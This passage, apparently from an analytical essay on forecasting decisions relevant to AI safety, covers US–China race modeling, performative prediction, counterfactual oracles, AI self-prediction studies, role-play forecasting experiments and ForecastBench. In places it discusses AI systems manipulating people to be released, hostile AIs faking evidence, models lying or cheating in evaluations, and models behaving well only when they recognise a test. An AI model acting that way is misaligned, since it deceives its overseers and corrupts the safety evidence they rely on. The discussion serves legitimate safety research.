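| How long would a 60 to 90 day wait delay the automation of AI research? | Trend extrapolation, if companies comply |
| Will Congress enact a waiting period by the end of 2027? | Base rates and incentive modeling |
| Will a lab keep a voluntary wait after a rival releases a stronger model? | Incentive modeling |
| Does each lab expect the others to keep their promises? | Belief modeling |
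| Will China's leaders race whatever the United States does? | Belief and intention modeling |
| Would an American pause make them more willing to negotiate? | Influence modeling |

For the first row, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if kept throughout. Lifland calls the uncertainty high, but the figures are useful for comparing policies. By the same modeling, delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two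 or three days.

The planner can judge from these numbers how much a wait would help if companies obey it, but not whether Congress will require one or whether a company would quietly make an exception. If the planner thinks there is a 20% chance of a law that delays automation by two months, and that companies would otherwise do nothing, the expected delay is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days. Doubling the chance of the law would increase the expected delay as much as doubling the length of the delay it causes.

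The rows about China matter most to Lifland, who thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if no deal is possible and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless. Almost every step of that plan depends on reading China's intentions correctly. Amodei's plan depends less on this, since he would keep developing AI and restricting chip exports while seeking cooperation.

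### Earlier forecasts of a race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay that predicted a race between the United States and China. He expected AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and a formal US government project to build such systems by 2027 or 2028. He also expected open-source AI to fade as American companies guarded their secrets, giving the United States a lasting lead.

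In a mid-2026 grading of eight of his predictions, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The three on track concern AI's abilities, the growth of effective compute, and investment, all of which a forecaster can largely extrapolate. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade. Chinese companies kept publishing strong models only about three to six months behind the best American ones. That prediction depended on what companies would choose to publish and whether rivals could copy what the leaders kept secret. Some readers think "wrong" is too harsh, since the best models are still secret.

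The government project was one of the open predictions. Officials have become more involved, as he expected, but the Fable order shows that a government can control a model's release without starting its own project.

The evidence of a race with China is also mixed. In the spring of 2026, Chinese spending on AI still looked small next to American spending, and Beijing was discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that put speed above everything else would probably have wanted them. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024. Aschenbrenner also expected China to steal American secrets. No such theft is known, but a successful one might stay hidden for years.

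Role-play is another way to forecast a race. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the parts of companies and governments as AI advances. In 2024, after 43 games over four years, facilitators reported that racing tended to make the game unstable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Preparation for *AI 2027* also included tabletop exercises.

Such exercises can reveal moves that a payoff table leaves out, like a company appealing to the public against its own government. But a player who has never run a lab may be a poor guide to how Altman or a Chinese official would act. Researchers have tested role-play against the outcomes of real conflicts, but the AI exercises have no comparable record. Their organisers mostly didn't turn the results into dated probabilities that anyone could score.

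### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, doubts that anyone can forecast a race well enough to rely on the forecast. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that states can't know what their rivals have developed, stolen or found out about them. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years. Even if both sides had the same facts, one might see aggression in what the other considers sensible hedging. Generals, scientists and politicians within one government may also interpret the same facts differently.

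Drexler concludes that states should choose strategies that work despite this uncertainty. They could inspect each other's systems without revealing sensitive details, build defensive weapons and look for arrangements that benefit everyone. He thinks certainty about who will win could be dangerous, since the side that expects to lose might take extreme measures, including nuclear ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information also suggests that such certainty could be dangerous.

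If he is right, better forecasts of actors are worth less than the argument's second premise implies. In the original two-lab example, suppose one lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will slow. Slowing and racing are then each worth 2 on average. With a perfect forecast, the lab would slow when the other slows and race when it races, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the forecast is worth 0.5. Now suppose the lab can slow on the condition that inspectors confirm the other is slowing too. If inspection lowers each payoff by 0.2, the lab gets 3.8 if the other slows and 0.8 if it races, an average of 2.3. The perfect forecast is then worth only 0.2.

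But an uncertain forecast can still be useful. A lab that can't be sure what its rival will do still has good reason to change its plan if the probability of a particular action rises from 45% to 55%. Drexler's claim that uncertainty creates pressure to cooperate is itself a forecast of how states will behave, and it may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. The participants in the race experiment also acted less safely when they feared falling behind, even though they didn't know how long the race would last.

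Inspections, too, work only if the rival lets the inspectors in, and someone has to judge whether it will and what might persuade it. Drexler's objection therefore weakens the second premise more for some decisions than for others. Research on verification and shared safety standards costs little and makes sense under almost any forecast of what China will do. But the United States could lose its lead if it paused and China kept going, so a planner who recommended a pause would have to rely on a forecast of China's response, however uncertain.

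## Forecasts that change what they predict, and AI systems that forecast themselves

If Chinese officials read a forecast of how they would respond to an American pause, the forecast might change their response. Many of the forecasts that safety planners want have this problem, because the actors being forecast can read them. Forecasting an AI system raises a different problem, since the system may behave differently during testing and may also be the one making the forecast.

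### Whether a published forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that he thought any authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Traffic forecasts can fail in the same way, because drivers who hear of a jam may take another road.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under certain conditions a public forecast can be correct even if it changes the outcome. Suppose that after a forecaster announces a probability P, the real probability is R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a *fixed point* of R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a fixed point exists if the outcome stays within limits and R is continuous,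 meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a probability, an announcement of 0 can't be too high and an announcement of 1 can't be too low, so if R is continuous, some announcement from 0 to 1 must be correct.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company will release a model recklessly, before finishing its safety tests. A published forecast would alarm regulators and the company's own staff, so announcing probability p lowers the real chance:

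Real chance = 0.6 − 0.4p

If announcing a probability p changes the real chance of an event to 0.6 − 0.4p, a forecaster who announces 60% lowers that chance to 36%, making the forecast wrong. Solving p = 0.6 − 0.4p gives p = 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, the only forecast that stays accurate once people hear it.

To find that number, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including, as Palacio-Vera points out, how much they will believe the forecast. If people only half trusted the forecaster and so reacted half as strongly, the real chance would be 0.6 − 0.2p, and the correct announcement would be 50%. Predicting the reaction to a single release requires influence modeling.

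A forecaster that made many similar forecasts might not need such a model. Computer scientists have studied this case since 2020 as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes its own target. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average by correcting for its past errors, without knowing in advance how people react. But the error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. A school system that predicts which pupils will drop out has thousands of cases to learn from, whereas the leading AI companies release only a few major models a year, and their reactions may change from one release to the next.

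### No correct forecast, or several

If people react abruptly to an announced forecast, every possible forecast may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a reckless release is 60%, but a regulator steps in whenever the forecast is above 50% and cuts the chance to 20%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any forecast above 50% is too high. Perdomo notes that school counselors often use a similar cut-off to decide which students get extra attention.

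Perdomo's method gets around the cut-off by choosing the forecast partly at random. If the forecaster announces 50% three times out of four and 51% the rest of the time, the real chance averages 50%. The forecasts look accurate to anyone who treats 50% and 51% as the same, but the 50% forecasts are wrong by 10 percentage points and the 51% forecasts by 31. Jordan (1980) also found, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

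In other cases, more than one forecast would be correct if announced. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. Two labs that will each slow down only if they expect the other to do so are also trackers. If both fully trust a forecaster, they will slow down if it announces that they will, and race if it announces that instead. Either forecast would be correct, so the forecaster chooses the outcome by choosing which one to announce.

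Scoring a forecaster on accuracy doesn't ensure that it chooses the forecast with the better effect. In one of Perdomo's examples, announcing 0% makes the real chance 1%, and announcing 100% makes it 99%. Either announcement gets an expected Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while a forecaster that always says about 50% is right on average but scores 0.25. If the event is a reckless release, a forecaster trained only to get a low score has as much reason to cause the release as to prevent it.

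*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes forecasting accurately from forecasting to influence events, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. People who warn about AI also want to prevent what they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should become self-negating prophecies. In the example of the reckless release, announcing 60% does more good than announcing 43%, because it lowers the real chance to 36%. But its expected Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.24 for announcing 43%, a forecast that stays accurate after it is announced. Forecasters who want to prevent disasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and people who notice this will believe them less.

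### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

One way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle* that answers this question. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, and the paper assumes that it might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this, because it earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer.

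Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer stays hidden and an automatic system waits for the outcome, then rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Since only hidden answers are rewarded, its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. For the reckless release, it would answer 60%.

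Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the network's errors fell to zero on the predictions that were kept hidden, but not on the ones people read.

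So the design gives up accuracy in every case where someone reads the answer. That may be acceptable for a warning, because a government deciding whether to step in wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. But if it wants to know how much the warning will help, it has to predict people's reactions without the oracle.

The oracle is also limited to questions whose outcomes an automatic system can check, and it learns only from erasures. With one question a week and a 1% chance of erasure, it would learn about once every two years. One warning in a hundred would go unread, however urgent. Nobody could ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

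The counterfactual oracle still needs a lot of social modeling. To predict whether a company will release a model recklessly, it must account for what the company wants and what the company expects its rivals to do. The design removes its reward for influencing people, but the oracle may still be able to influence them.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a powerful model that only predicts what it would observe in the world. They worry that it might choose self-fulfilling predictions because those are the easiest to get right. For example, if it predicts that shares will fall, people may sell and make them fall. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it is enough for the model to assume that nobody will read its prediction, because other AI systems might guess what it would have predicted and act on that, so the prediction could still affect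 the outcome.

They therefore suggest asking the model to predict a world with no powerful AI, for instance one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories or AI progress has stalled. Their main aim is to get useful work out of the model, such as the safety research that people would do in that world. This approach doesn't work for forecasting an AI race, because a model that assumes there are no powerful AI systems can't predict what OpenAI will do when Anthropic releases one.

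The proposal also becomes risky if the imagined world is too unlikely. The model can use only evidence it could observe, such as news reports, and a hidden, hostile AI might have faked them. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance to such an AI already existing, and assumes the AI would fake whatever reports people ask about. If the reports describe a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that they are fake is only about 2%. If the disaster has a 0.01% chance, that figure rises to about 91%. The model would then mostly be predicting what a hostile AI would write, which Hubinger and colleagues think could be extremely dangerous to read.

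### Whether AI systems can predict themselves

A model that predicts its own next answer faces an extreme case of the fixed-point problem because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, whatever it says is a correct prediction. Safety researchers would rather know how a model will behave later, in situations they can't easily test. It would help if the model knew something about itself that outsiders don't.

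*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. The researchers asked models about simple properties of answers they hadn't yet given, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior and tested them on new tasks. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

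The advantage disappeared on a question more relevant to safety, which was whether a model would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Researchers have since disputed what this advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research which found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond this similarity. A forecaster might then predict a system nearly as well with a closely related model as with the system itself.

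The evidence of self-knowledge is better when researchers teach a model something new. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a choice, then asked how much each feature mattered to them. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training, which could only guess. But the trained models may have learned a fact about their preferences and later repeated it without observing how they were deciding.

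Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules as an agent. They then compared methods for predicting how often a model would show a given behavior in different situations. They scored each method by correlation, where 1 means it ranks the situations perfectly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

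| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model also sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions but describes "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
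| Other models see the questions and describe themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was the worst way to predict its behavior, and using the base rate from other models was the best. For behaviors that were harmful at high rates, models put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. More advanced models were no better at describing themselves, though the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

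A reference class of other models' behavior predicted what a model would do better than every attempt to ask the model itself. This counts against the premise that forecasting actors well takes social modeling, at least when the actors are AI systems. However, the reference class failed where models differed most from one another. In an evaluation of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, other models' behavior had a correlation of −0.09 with the target model's, and the target model's own prediction after seeing the questions reached only 0.11. A planner would have learned little from either method about which of two new agents would break the rules.

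Training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models could learn to predict themselves on similar questions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before training. By contrast, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models' descriptions of themselves shifted when researchers realigned them. So a self-description may reveal a large change in a model's general character even if it can't predict how often the model will lie in a particular situation.

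### Forecasting rare behavior before release

Developers also want to forecast behavior that is too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but it will almost certainly happen at least once in a million user requests. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that as a behavior gets rarer, it becomes impractical to find examples just by collecting more of a model's answers.

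Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate the risk of rare bad behavior across a far larger set of requests. They first measure how likely each test request is to produce the behavior, which might be once in a thousand attempts for one request and once in a million for another. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous requests to estimate the risk from the worst request in the larger set. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as getting instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

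With a factor-of-ten error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Even so, it may be precise enough to decide whether to delay a release. The method extrapolates trends and needs no theory of the model's goals, although Jones and colleagues also used it on power-seeking behavior.

But it assumes that the requests in the test are like those the model will get after release. A model that can tell tests from real use may break this assumption. Suppose it would misbehave in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them. Developers will see misbehaviour in one test task out of 10,000, and even a perfect extrapolation will be too low by a factor of ten. If the model recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour, however many tests they run.

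This can happen even if the model isn't plotting anything, because it may have learned to be more careful when a request looks artificial. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they couldn't check whether models recognised their agent evaluations as tests, so some of the advanced models that hardly ever misbehaved may have behaved well only because they noticed they were being evaluated. Base rates from other models don't solve this, because those models may have recognised the tests too. To correct the forecast, developers would have to estimate how often the model recognises a test and what it does differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

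That estimate is also hard to make for a successor that doesn't exist yet. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a closely related system when direct testing is impossible, but a more capable successor may be better at recognising tests than the systems related to it.

### Whether modeling an AI system is social modeling

Whether forecasting an AI system involves social modeling depends on the method. Extrapolating a trend, as Jones and colleagues did, doesn't require it, and neither does using the average of other models' behavior as a base rate. But predicting that a system will hide something because it expects an inspection means modeling beliefs and intentions, even if the system has nothing like human beliefs. The forecaster has to work out what the system expects its overseers, who are usually people, to do.

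It is difficult to give a forecaster models of AI systems while withholding models of people. A forecaster trained on records of AI agents writing software in closed test environments, which contain very little human behavior, might predict how often an agent will cheat on a task. But to predict whether a chatbot will abandon a correct answer when a user objects, it needs some idea of how users object. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting such text well requires a model of the writers and the world around them. A forecaster that predicted a chatbot in detail would probably learn a good deal about people indirectly.

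Keeping only the models of AI systems might not be safer, either. Hubinger and colleagues want a predictive model to predict people and avoid predicting powerful AI systems, because an accurate prediction of what a hostile AI would write could be as harmful as text from the AI itself. This danger is greatest when the forecaster writes out a system's full answers or plans. A forecaster that gives only the probability that a system will cheat reveals much less, though someone still has to decide whether to trust the number.

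## Predicting decisions in eight real conflicts: role-play, analogies and game theory

Asking an AI model about itself predicted its behavior less accurately than looking at what other models did. Experiments on conflicts between people had a similar result years earlier. Experts who thought about what each side would do predicted the decisions barely better than chance, experts who looked for similar past conflicts did better, and students who acted out the conflicts did best. Because people used different methods to forecast the same real decisions, these experiments test fairly directly the premise that forecasting actors well takes social modeling.

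### Eight conflicts and four methods

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran most of the experiments in the early 2000s. The experiments built on earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Stuart Armstrong who modeled AI races). Green and Armstrong wrote short accounts of real conflicts and disguised most of them. In one conflict, artists occupied a Dutch museum to demand more state support. In another, Iraq and Syria moved troops to their border in a dispute over the Euphrates. Each account came with three to six possible decisions, and participants chose the one they thought the parties had made.

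Some participants used only their judgment. Green also asked game theorists for forecasts, and 23 provided them. In *simulated interaction*, a form of role-play, each student took one role and read about the conflict. The students then met the other side and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested *structured analogies* in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) by asking experts to list similar past conflicts, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the options they were given. The outcome of the most similar conflict became the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. The table compares their results with those in Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005).

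| Conflict | Guessing | Novices' judgment | Game theorists | Experts' analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' museum sit-in | 17% | 5% | 6% | 27% | 29% |
| American football pay demand | 25% | 13% | 29% | 57% | 60% |
| Appliance sales in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Steel plant purchase | 33% | 35% | 22% | 38% | 59% |
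| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

Experts who used only their judgment were right 32% of the time, about the same as novices. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it winning all eight would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. Green had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected, and they thought game theorists would do better, with median guesses of 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

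More social modeling doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. Structured analogies are close to reference-class forecasting, although an expert needs some understanding of the parties to judge which conflicts are similar. Game theorists did worse than the experts with analogies in seven of the eight conflicts, even though game theory models incentives, which should add something to base rates. In simulated interaction, the parties' beliefs and reactions develop as the role-playing students argue, so nobody has to work them out in advance.

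### How a committee bought two steel plants

Green based the steel conflict on a television documentary about an investment decision at British Steel, which he renamed Zenith. In his scenario, it is 1975 and a left-leaning government has just nationalised Zenith, which is losing $10 million a week. A foreign supplier offers one new plant for $26 million or two for $43 million. Zenith's planners calculate that production would cost $126 a unit with one plant and $116 with two, compared with $112 using existing technology. They also expect demand to be too low to justify even one new plant, and the chairman wants to cut capital spending by $50 million.

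On those figures Zenith should buy nothing, and 56% of the game theorists predicted that decision. But the chairman has said he prefers two plants, which could go to a region that traditionally supports the governing party and is about to lose many jobs. He comes from that region, and the government appointed him expecting him to be sympathetic to its promises there.

Students in groups of ten played the members of Zenith's policy committee. They wore badges with their characters' names and could talk privately before the meeting. The chief planner was proud of his analysis but young, junior and ambitious. The manager negotiating the purchase would gain responsibilities if it went ahead, and the finance director wanted a satisfactory return. Ten of the 17 groups decided to buy two plants, as the real company had.

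The game theorists had the same facts, including a description of every role. But they didn't sit in a meeting where the planners told a powerful chairman that his preferred option made no financial sense. Such social pressure is a plausible reason for the difference, though the groups' decisions alone can't confirm it.

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends using the share of groups that reach a decision as the probability of that decision. Here, 10 of the 17 groups chose two plants, which gives a probability of 59%. Running several sessions also makes the method more reliable. Single sessions were wrong 38% of the time, but the most common decision across sessions was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The most common forecast by game theorists was right in three.

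### Thinking about a role and playing it

People often try to predict what opponents will do by imagining themselves in the opponents' position, which is belief and intention modeling. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this method on nine conflicts. Students who thought about how each party would see the situation were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time, while groups who played the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time.

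Armstrong had seen the same thing in two earlier conflicts. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the situation from the parties' perspective. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who hadn't seen the descriptions. He thinks experts struggle because each reaction depends on the one before. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each of four successive reactions correctly, the chance of getting all four right is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

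So an AI forecaster might gain little from its knowledge of people if it listed what each side wanted and then named the likely result, as the naval postgraduates did.

More experienced game theorists weren't more accurate either. Those with at least five years' experience were right 29% of the time, and those with less were right 38% of the time. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes another study of experts' unaided forecasts of conflicts, in which high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and low-confidence ones 41%. These results suggest that a safety planner couldn't find the good forecasts by asking the most experienced or confident people, though the samples are too small to show that confidence makes forecasts worse.

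Role-play seems to work best when two parties are in conflict. Washington and Lee University's mock conventions, in which students represent many states and interest groups, correctly predicted 13 of 18 presidential nominees up to 1984. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times. Role-play is therefore more promising for forecasting a standoff between Anthropic and the Commerce Department than for forecasting a vote in Congress.

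Role-play is also affordable. Green (2002) estimated in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* that ten role-plays would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description. Getting leaders to believe the result may be harder. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how their competitors would behave in a new market, but ignored the forecast because it contradicted their own beliefs. One of them later told Green that the forecast had been right.

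### When analogies do as well as role-play

One expert's answers on the telephone takeover show how structured analogies can fail. Expander, a large company, had made a hostile bid for the whole of Localville, which wanted to sell only its mobile business. The expert thought of three analogies and rated their similarity: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast came from the highest-rated analogy, the bank takeover, which implied that Expander would buy all of Localville at about the price it had offered. Expander actually bought only the mobile business, as the lowest-rated analogy had implied.

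Forecasts made with this method were right 38% of the time when the expert thought of one analogy and 56% of the time when the expert thought of two or more. If an expert with two or more analogies also had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60%, about the same as for simulated interaction. The 22 personal forecasts that contradicted the expert's own analogies were right 25% of the time, while the analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

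The 60% figure counts against the premise that forecasting actors well requires social modeling, since forecasts based on a good set of past cases were as accurate as those based on people reacting to one another. But the figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and the method requires experts who have lived through something similar. Few people could have offered two close precedents for the government's order to withdraw Fable.

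### Where game theorists did well

Green's 2002 study included a conflict that the table leaves out. Medical scientists had unanimously recommended that Upjohn stop selling its drug Panalba. Upjohn kept selling it and fought the regulator's attempt to ban it. Of the game theorists, 84% predicted this, compared with 76% of the role-playing groups and 34% of people using their judgment. When Armstrong asked people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose to fight the ban. The game theorists may have predicted Upjohn's decision so well because, like Anthropic's decision about a long pause, it depended mostly on one company's interests.

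Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for excluding Panalba because the role-players were all board members and nobody played the regulator. Green excluded it in 2005. Adding it back to the eight conflicts raises the game theorists' average from 31% to 37%, while novices stay at 31% and role-play reaches 63%. The claim that game theorists are no better than novices therefore depends on excluding Panalba, their best result.

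The experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. Five economics students rated how far the explanations in the 2002 study applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

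### How far to trust the results

Different people used each method, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of who used it. Armstrong argued that the differences favored game theory. The game theorists had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and knew that Green would publish their names. Many role-players were students in a class and had never tried the method before.

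Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge. He had collected much of the role-play data and had arranged for the journal to accept Green's 2002 paper as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He did ask believers in game theory to repeat the study, but in 2005 Green still knew of no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's.

The choice of conflicts may matter more. Armstrong warned that researchers tend to pick cases with surprising outcomes, which make ordinary judgment look bad. In three of the eight conflicts (the artists, the football players and the appliances), novices did much worse than guessing, and all three came from Armstrong's earlier research. In the other five, average accuracy was 43% for novices, 38% for game theorists, 46% for experts' analogies and 66% for simulated interaction. Simulated interaction therefore kept a large lead, but experts' analogies were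 hardly better than novices' judgment.

Participants also had an easier task than a real forecaster because they chose from a list of options. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the options after the conflict had ended. The wording of the options also affects the scores. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists expected a strike, but only 29% correctly expected a long one. Armstrong reports that 60% of the role-plays led to a strike, without giving its length. If he means a strike of any length, the game theorists were better at predicting whether there would be a strike, which was what mattered to the insurance company then selling strike cover.

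Green tried to allow for near misses by having five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6 out of 10, game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1. Few participants recognised a disguised conflict, and the researchers excluded nearly all who did, so recognition is a smaller worry. The football forecast couldn't have relied on hindsight, because a newspaper published Armstrong's prediction before the strike began.

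### Language models as the players

Language models could role-play a conflict hundreds of times in less time than it takes to recruit ten groups of students. That would help only if the models' decisions resembled those of real companies and governments.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. When a model wrote out a discussion between players, the players didn't really interact, although interaction seems to be what makes role-play accurate. The simulations also failed to reflect players' backgrounds and preferences. The study compared the models with human players rather than with a real crisis, so it can't show which would have forecast better.

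Some designs are closer to thinking about roles than to playing them. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) instructs a single model to make decisions for five governments, with 15 decisions in each of two rounds. A model that chooses every side's moves may miss the same reactions that a human expert misses. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares a model's predictions of how certain people would act in a trust game with what it does when it plays those people. A difference between the two wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since Green's students were more accurate when they played the roles than when they predicted.

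*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project in which language models simulate the two world wars. The simulations can be compared with what happened, but the models' training data includes how those wars ended. Green could ask people whether they recognised a conflict, whereas a model may use what it learned in training without reporting it. His eight conflicts would now be a poor test of language models too, because his descriptions and results have been online for years.

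A fairer test would use disputes that are still open. Researchers could have separate models play the company and the government, record how often each decision came up, and score those frequencies once the real parties had decided. They would also need forecasts of the same disputes from analogies and from student role-players. Otherwise a good score might mean only that the disputes were easy to predict.

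## How AI forecasters do on trends and on political decisions

AI systems already forecast hundreds of open questions at a time, mostly without role-play. They search the news, have one or more language models estimate a probability, and combine the estimates. If these systems are weaker at predicting people than at extending trends, they should score worse on questions that depend on someone's decision.

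### What ForecastBench asks

The main test comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions, half of them *dataset questions* and half *market questions*. The institute generates dataset questions by applying templates to time series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It takes market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and these often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment, because language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates.

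AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By July a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions too, which no AI had done before. AI caught up on the trend-like dataset questions only about two months before it caught up on market questions.

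However, the two kinds of question don't separate trends from choices. Armed groups choose when to fight, and the fighting then appears in a time series. Market questions can also be about outcomes that nobody decides. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's own examples of market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

### The dispute over parity

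Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each answered once, working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and earlier research found that teams beat individuals. Since then, the AI systems have kept improving and have answered newer questions.

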